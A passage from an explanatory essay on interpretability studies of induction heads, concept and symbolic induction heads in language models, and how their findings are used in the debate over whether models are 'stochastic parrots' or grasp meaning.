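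Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They chose the heads for being interesting and could not trace in the weights how either one works. They suggest two explanations. The heads may run a general "find something similar" procedure, with literal copying as the special case where the most similar thing is identical. Or the heads may copy literally when their input is raw tokens and do something more abstract when it is the output of earlier layers.

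### Copying words instead of tokens

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later found that much of this work is divided between heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words, which the paper calls concept induction heads. The study covered four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Feucht and colleagues tested heads using words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by the word, then the same string again followed by "w". They recorded each head's output at the last random token before the second "w", then transplanted it into a prompt with the same second half but a different first half, which gave no basis for predicting "waxwing". If the transplant raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head was probably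 carrying the whole word. To find token-level heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The highest-scoring heads on the two tests hardly overlapped, and they attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", its token-level heads attended to the word's first token, while its concept heads attended to the last token, where models tend to collect information about the whole word.

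Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group in turn while the models copied or translated lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-level heads, it failed at copying nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words with either group ablated. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but ablating token-level heads in Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

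With their top 32 token-level heads ablated, models asked to copy whole passages paraphrased them instead. Llama-2-7b turned "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times", and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. A circuit that could only repeat strings would have produced errors or nothing useful, so the models evidently had a second route that preserved much of a passage's content without its exact wording.

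To test what the concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 from a prompt that asked for the Spanish word for "child" to be translated into Italian. They put these outputs into a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese, and Llama-2-7b answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they transplanted the outputs of function-vector heads instead, the model gave the same word in a different language. So the concept heads largely determine which word the model gives, and the function-vector heads largely determine which task it does with that word.

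Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of the concept heads to filter Llama-2-7b's internal vectors. They tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, whose result should be closest to Beijing. The sums were correct 80% of the time after filtering and 47% of the time on the raw vectors. The token-level heads picked out spelling-like relations, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

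### Rules about positions

Translation and synonyms still depend on what a model learned about particular words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a task where such knowledge doesn't help. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, made from random tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a third example. After "mur qel mur" and "vop tiz vop", for instance, the correct continuation of "dak lin" is "dak". An ordinary induction head cannot predict this, because "lin" has not occurred before. The model completed the patterns correctly 95% of the time.

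Yang and colleagues propose that it solves the task in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one by its role, as a repeat of the first token (A) or of the second (B).
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the sequence of roles. If both examples ended in A, the third should too.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up which token has the role of A in the third example and output it.

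To find the heads of the first two stages, they built pairs of prompts whose complete examples ended in the same token, but with that token in a different role in each prompt. They then copied one head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. A head that carried only the token would change nothing at the end of an example, but one that carried the role should push the answer from A towards B. A few heads had this effect. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. In a control that removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the probability fell that far only after almost all the heads in the model were removed.

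Despite their name, symbolic induction heads are mostly not induction heads. Yang and colleagues found that heads' symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with their prefix-matching scores, but 0.82 with their function-vector scores. The result is therefore strong evidence that a language model can follow a rule that mentions no particular token, but it adds little to the case that ordinary induction heads do so. The abstraction is also incomplete, because the outputs of the heads in the first two stages still carried some information about which tokens the prompt used.

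Whether a model learns such a rule depends on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. These models formed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the final position until the right token was in the part of the vector that determines the output.

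In some training sets, each token appeared only as A or only as B, so a model could succeed by memorizing each token's role. Li and Webb tested for the rule by changing the role marked in the model's internal vectors and counting how often the answer changed to match. The answer did so 98% of the time in models trained without this bias and almost never in models trained with complete bias, although both kinds were nearly perfect on ordinary test items. When Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles, models trained on a biased vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies still worked. The same architecture can therefore learn token statistics or a general rule, and a high score on familiar material doesn't show which one a model has learned.

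### Similarity and meaning

Feucht and colleagues use "concept" narrowly, to mean a word or name made of several tokens. A concept head is an attention head that helps predict the second of those tokens. Yang and colleagues use "symbol" to mean a role in a three-token pattern. Neither term implies that the model connects a word with anything in the world.

Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent, which concerns something outside language. Matching by similarity does not meet that definition. The translation head relates expressions to other expressions, as do the concept heads, which take in a Spanish word and help output a Chinese one. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone. A bilingual dictionary would not help a reader who knew neither language.

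The best case for a different verdict rests on Bender and Koller's notion of conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across its uses. A vector that yields "child" in whichever language the prompt specifies looks a little like that. But conventional meaning, too, has to connect with something outside language, and Feucht and colleagues tested only which words the model produced. Similarity matching would not have surprised Bender and Koller either, since in 2020 they already called it well established that word vectors learned from text reflect grammatical classes and similarities between words.

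Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. People know what a postage stamp is because they know how it relates to paying, letters and delivery, and they would recognize one that was made of glass or existed only online. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine can exist. These examples count against equating meaning with physical reference, but Bender and Koller's claim is broader, because they allow intents to be about abstract or purely hypothetical worlds, as long as those worlds are not themselves made of language.

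If Piantadosi and Hill are right that only the relations between a model's internal states can settle what it means by a word, then the experiments on heads bear directly on meaning. The language-neutral vectors and the Athens–Beijing sums would be evidence of some meaning, though they cover only a small part of what people know about a child or a capital city. Failures would also count as evidence. Oskin hid a fact in a long document and asked about it by its exact name or by a description, as if asking about "the pet" when the text said "the cat". When the fact was about a thousand tokens back, descriptions worked at least 90% of the time. At 32,000 tokens or more, they worked at most 16% of the time in every model tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. That model still found the fact by its exact name about 90% of the time at 128,000 tokens.

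## How the finding is used in the parrot debate

People began using induction heads in arguments about what language models are before most studies of what the heads match had appeared. These arguments rely mainly on the simple circuit, which finds a matching token and copies the one after it. Writers who reject the parrot view stress that the circuit follows a general rule. The opposite argument, that a copying circuit shows models to be parrots, is much harder to find in print.

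### From a fixed table to a variable

Olsson and colleagues wrote in March 2022 that induction heads do not memorize a fixed table of n-gram statistics, because their rule works whatever the two tokens are. A month later Nelson Elhage, who worked on both Anthropic papers, went slightly further. He said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) that the circuit looked "a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

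In the article's example, a two-layer model given "Doctor Gigamuru went to the store because Doctor" can predict "Gigamuru" without having seen the made-up surname in training. Elhage was contrasting the circuit with memorized associations, which is a weak standard for abstract reasoning. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI cautioned in the same article that the researchers claimed only that induction heads seemed to be involved, not that they had explained "the entire mechanism".

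A sceptic could use another of the article's examples. The prompt contains the question of what 48 plus 76 is, the answer 124, and then the same question again. A large model answers correctly, but it doesn't need to add the numbers, because an induction head can copy the 124. The circuit that reminded Elhage of abstract reasoning can therefore also make a model appear to do arithmetic when it isn't.

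Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, developed the argument further by comparing the circuit to variable binding. In a conventional program, a variable is a place in memory whose contents can change while the instructions that use it stay the same. The previous-token head stores a token's identity in a reserved part of the next position's vector, and the induction head later reads that part, whatever token it holds. Millière and Buckner call this "somewhat analogous" to how conventional programs look up a variable's value. The comparison matters because Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of neural networks, has long held that reasoning requires operations on variables.

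They also borrow a term from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who calls a computation "non-content-specific" if it applies the same procedure regardless of what its inputs represent. The textbook circuit fits this definition well, but one of their examples does not. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The dog", they suggest, an induction head can treat "dog" as a cue to repeat the sequence, even if "dog" never stood next to "sat" in training. But "dog" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so the textbook circuit has nothing to match. A head that matches similar words might manage it, but only because training gave "cat" and "dog" similar vectors, so the result would depend on content. Such a head would be evidence of generalization by similarity, not of non-content-specific computation.

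### Extrapolation directed by the context

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, reject both the parrot view and the view that models reason as people do. They propose that a model extrapolates from its training data and that the prompt determines which parts it uses. For a model trained only to predict text, worked examples in the prompt select those parts. After further training on instructions, a plain request can also select them.

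Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues open their argument against the parrot view with altered arithmetic. The prompt contains "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", followed by "8 + 3 =", and the model answers 12, because each example adds one to the true sum. They argue that the most likely token after "8 + 3" is 11, so a system that only produced the most likely next token would have got this wrong. However, this rules out only a system that ignores the rest of its prompt. Bender and colleagues defined language models as systems trained to predict a token from its context, and in this context 12 may well be the most likely token. A literal induction head doesn't explain the answer either, since it would copy 5 or 20, the numbers that followed the earlier equals signs.

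In discussing induction heads, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues note that models can complete a repeated pattern of random tokens, which they cannot have memorized. They call this "compelling evidence" against the parrot view, but qualify it with a study by Jingcheng Niu and colleagues, which Tayyar Madabushi co-wrote. The study found that models complete such patterns less well when the tokens were rare in the training data. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that what looks like an algorithm is still closely tied to that data.

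This finding counts against the comparison with variables, because a variable in a program works equally well for every value. But it doesn't show that models complete the patterns from memory. Training adjusts the vector of a rare token relatively few times, so a head might match that token poorly while following the same general rule. The usual test for induction heads would not reveal the problem, because it leaves out the rarest tokens.

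Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues extend the induction rule from random tokens to useful tasks by suggesting that its A and B can stand for larger things, such as a movie review and the opinion it expresses. Models can still classify reviews when the examples swap the positive and negative labels or replace them with "Foo" and "Bar", and the researchers take this to mean that pattern completion is central here too. This is the weakest step in their argument, because function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in larger models, and the HAPAX model did better at several kinds of task after training that discouraged copying.

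They also argue that models get no higher than understanding on an educational scale that runs from remembering through understanding to applying knowledge to new problems. Part of their evidence is a test in which GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of planning puzzles about colored blocks. When unrelated words replaced the usual names in the puzzles, it solved none without an example and 2% with one. AI systems have since proved open problems in mathematics, which counts against such a ceiling. Critics of the parrot view can also cite these proofs, though they are separate from the evidence on induction heads.

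### Replies from the parrot paper's authors

Few critics, if any, seem to have argued explicitly that induction heads support the parrot view, though a sceptic could say that a component for continuing repeated strings is what one would expect to find in a stochastic parrot. More often, a work discusses both subjects without connecting them. *Reading Without a Reader*, for example, covers induction heads in its account of how transformers work, and the parrot paper in a separate discussion of whether a system can get meaning from text alone.

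Two of the parrot paper's authors wrote about the phrase again in blog posts in 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots*, posted in May, Bender (2026) recalls that she has watched people use it on social media since the paper came out. Her interest was at first linguistic, because it is rare to see a new phrase develop from the beginning.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes a language model as stitching together sequences from its training data. This fits induction heads badly in one respect, because an induction head can also repeat a made-up pair like "qel vop" that appears only in the prompt. If the description counted the prompt as a source too, it would easily fit an induction head's output. But it would also exclude much less, because it would cover both a model that repeats memorized passages and one that applies a general rule to new material.

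In her March post *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" only to language models, not to the larger AI systems built around them. She writes that language models are "not designed for verbatim playback of text" and that they instead parrot smaller spans, selecting each according to whether it is a probable continuation. The strength of this claim depends on the size of the spans. If a span can be a single token, any text a model could write is a recombination of pieces from its training data, as is any text a person could write with the same vocabulary.

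Mitchell is mainly concerned that people associate fluent language with intelligence and mistakenly conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. She warns that when output seems human, people make assumptions about the mechanism behind it. The repeated sum in Quanta's article illustrates this warning well. The warning is a good reason to study mechanisms directly, but it doesn't show what those mechanisms are. Induction heads are part of the language model itself, so Mitchell's exemption for larger systems doesn't remove them from the dispute.

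### Several claims under one name

The debate is difficult partly because people now use "stochastic parrot" for several different claims. Some mean that a model works like an old n-gram model, with statistics fixed in training. Others mean that its abilities are brittle and will fail on unfamiliar material. Experiments can test both claims. Another claim is that using language requires being answerable to other people for what one says. No discovery about attention heads could refute that, because it concerns a speaker's place in society rather than the process that produces the words.

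Induction heads are most informative about the claim that a model with fixed weights cannot update its beliefs and only completes patterns. Before "qel vop" appears in a prompt, the model has no basis for predicting "vop" after "qel". Afterwards it does. In the n-gram analysis by D'Angelo and colleagues, the model's prediction keeps shifting as the prompt supplies more counts. The model is updating in the sense that it revises its predictions in response to evidence.

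In-context learning does not carry over to the next prompt, because the model's weights stay the same. Someone who thinks that learning requires a lasting change can therefore accept every experimental result and still deny that the model has learned anything, so the disagreement is about the meaning of "learning". "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" could have addressed this question in 2021, since OpenAI researchers had described in-context learning in GPT-3 in 2020.

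### Running an algorithm

An argument from induction heads against the parrot view has to rely on the fact that the circuit's rule applies to tokens that never appeared together in training. The simplest argument is that a model containing an induction head cannot be a parrot because the head runs an algorithm. This is not enough, because every computer program runs an algorithm, including an n-gram model, which calculates probabilities by counting sequences.

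That fact refutes the idea that a model answers from a stored table. In principle, someone could still write out a table of a trained model's predictions, because its weights are fixed and each possible prompt leads to one set of probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 512 tokens, the table would have 50,000⁵¹² rows, or about 10²⁴⁰⁶. No computer could store it, and no training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of those prompts. A model must therefore compute its predictions from something far more compact, and induction heads are one of the best-understood examples of how it does so.

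The argument does not address the part of the parrot claim about meaning. Millière and Buckner describe three conditions that philosophers commonly set for saying a pattern of activity in a model represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, affect the model's behavior in a way that matters for the task, and be capable of being wrong. The mark "preceded by qel" plausibly meets all three, since a researcher could overwrite it with a false one and send the induction head to the wrong place. But the mark represents a token in the prompt, which is linguistic form. Bender and Koller never denied that a system could represent form, and their octopus does so very well.

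Other experiments bear more directly on meaning. Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to match. In an earlier study, Belinda Li and colleagues used language models trained further on stories about draining beakers. They combined internal vectors from two stories in which different beakers were emptied. The model then more often continued the text as if both beakers were empty, though not always.

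These models kept track of a situation as well as a string of words, which no induction head has to do, so the experiments are evidence about whether models represent more than patterns in text. Millière and Buckner call the evidence tentative and note that both experiments used narrow, simple settings. It doesn't settle the matter for Bender and Koller, because a system that has never had contact with a beaker may still treat a described one as only a pattern in text.

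### Copying

The opposite inference, that models are parrots because induction heads copy, has a problem even if we consider only those heads. An induction head copies from the prompt, whereas Bender and colleagues' sentence is about repeating training data. Copying from the prompt is also often the right thing to do, and it is compatible with either understanding or a lack of it. A person who reads about Doctor Gigamuru and expects the name again is repeating a string too, but we don't conclude from this that the person understands nothing.

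The larger problem is that the inference is about a whole model but rests on one component. Feucht and colleagues found that models could still translate with their token-copying heads switched off, and the HAPAX model learned to turn verbs into the past tense even though its copying accuracy was only about a third of the usual level. In a smaller example from *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the induction circuit left one measure of how the models handle the written forms of words essentially unchanged, at 1.009 times its original size.

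None of this shows that the other components have any contact with meaning. They could all be manipulating form in more complicated ways. But showing that requires studying those components, not just induction heads. Similarly, finding one general rule in a model does not show that the model as a whole reasons.

### How later papers restate the hypothesis

Judging a model by its induction heads seems more reasonable if these heads produce nearly all in-context learning, and some later papers give that impression. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) cite Olsson and colleagues as arguing that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in transformers. This is a fair summary of the hypothesis, but it omits that Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for the corresponding claim about large models as only medium and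 correlational. Pouw and colleagues then cite Crosbie and Shutova's ablations as corroboration, although those measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference.

Their own experiment used SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on speech, which had to read a sentence aloud after seeing examples of text paired with recordings. They ranked heads by how strongly they matched repeated speech tokens and repeated text tokens, and took the top 50 for each. The two groups shared 25 heads. Ablating either group hurt performance badly, as did ablating only the 25 heads specific to speech. Ablating random heads hurt performance much less.

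The experiment by Pouw and colleagues extends the causal evidence to a new kind of data. But they write in the abstract that ablating the top induction heads "completely removes" the ability to learn from examples, while in the results section they report only a substantial drop. They also did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from losing induction.

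In their review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep more of the original caution. They say that ablations show that induction heads support in-context learning in the small attention-only model, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers. They also point out that ablating a head in a finished model cannot show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. For that claim they rely on the smeared-key experiment, which changed when the circuit could form.

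They estimate that an identified circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behavior it is meant to account for, which is another reason not to treat one as the whole story. They also report that a sudden jump in ability doesn't require a sudden change in any one head. In controlled experiments, many heads developed induction gradually, and their combined effect produced the jump. The abrupt improvement reported in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that a model discovers a rule all at once.

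Barez and colleagues are less careful about the token-loss difference. They present it as a way to isolate one capability, the use of earlier context, although Olsson and colleagues had acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular ability.
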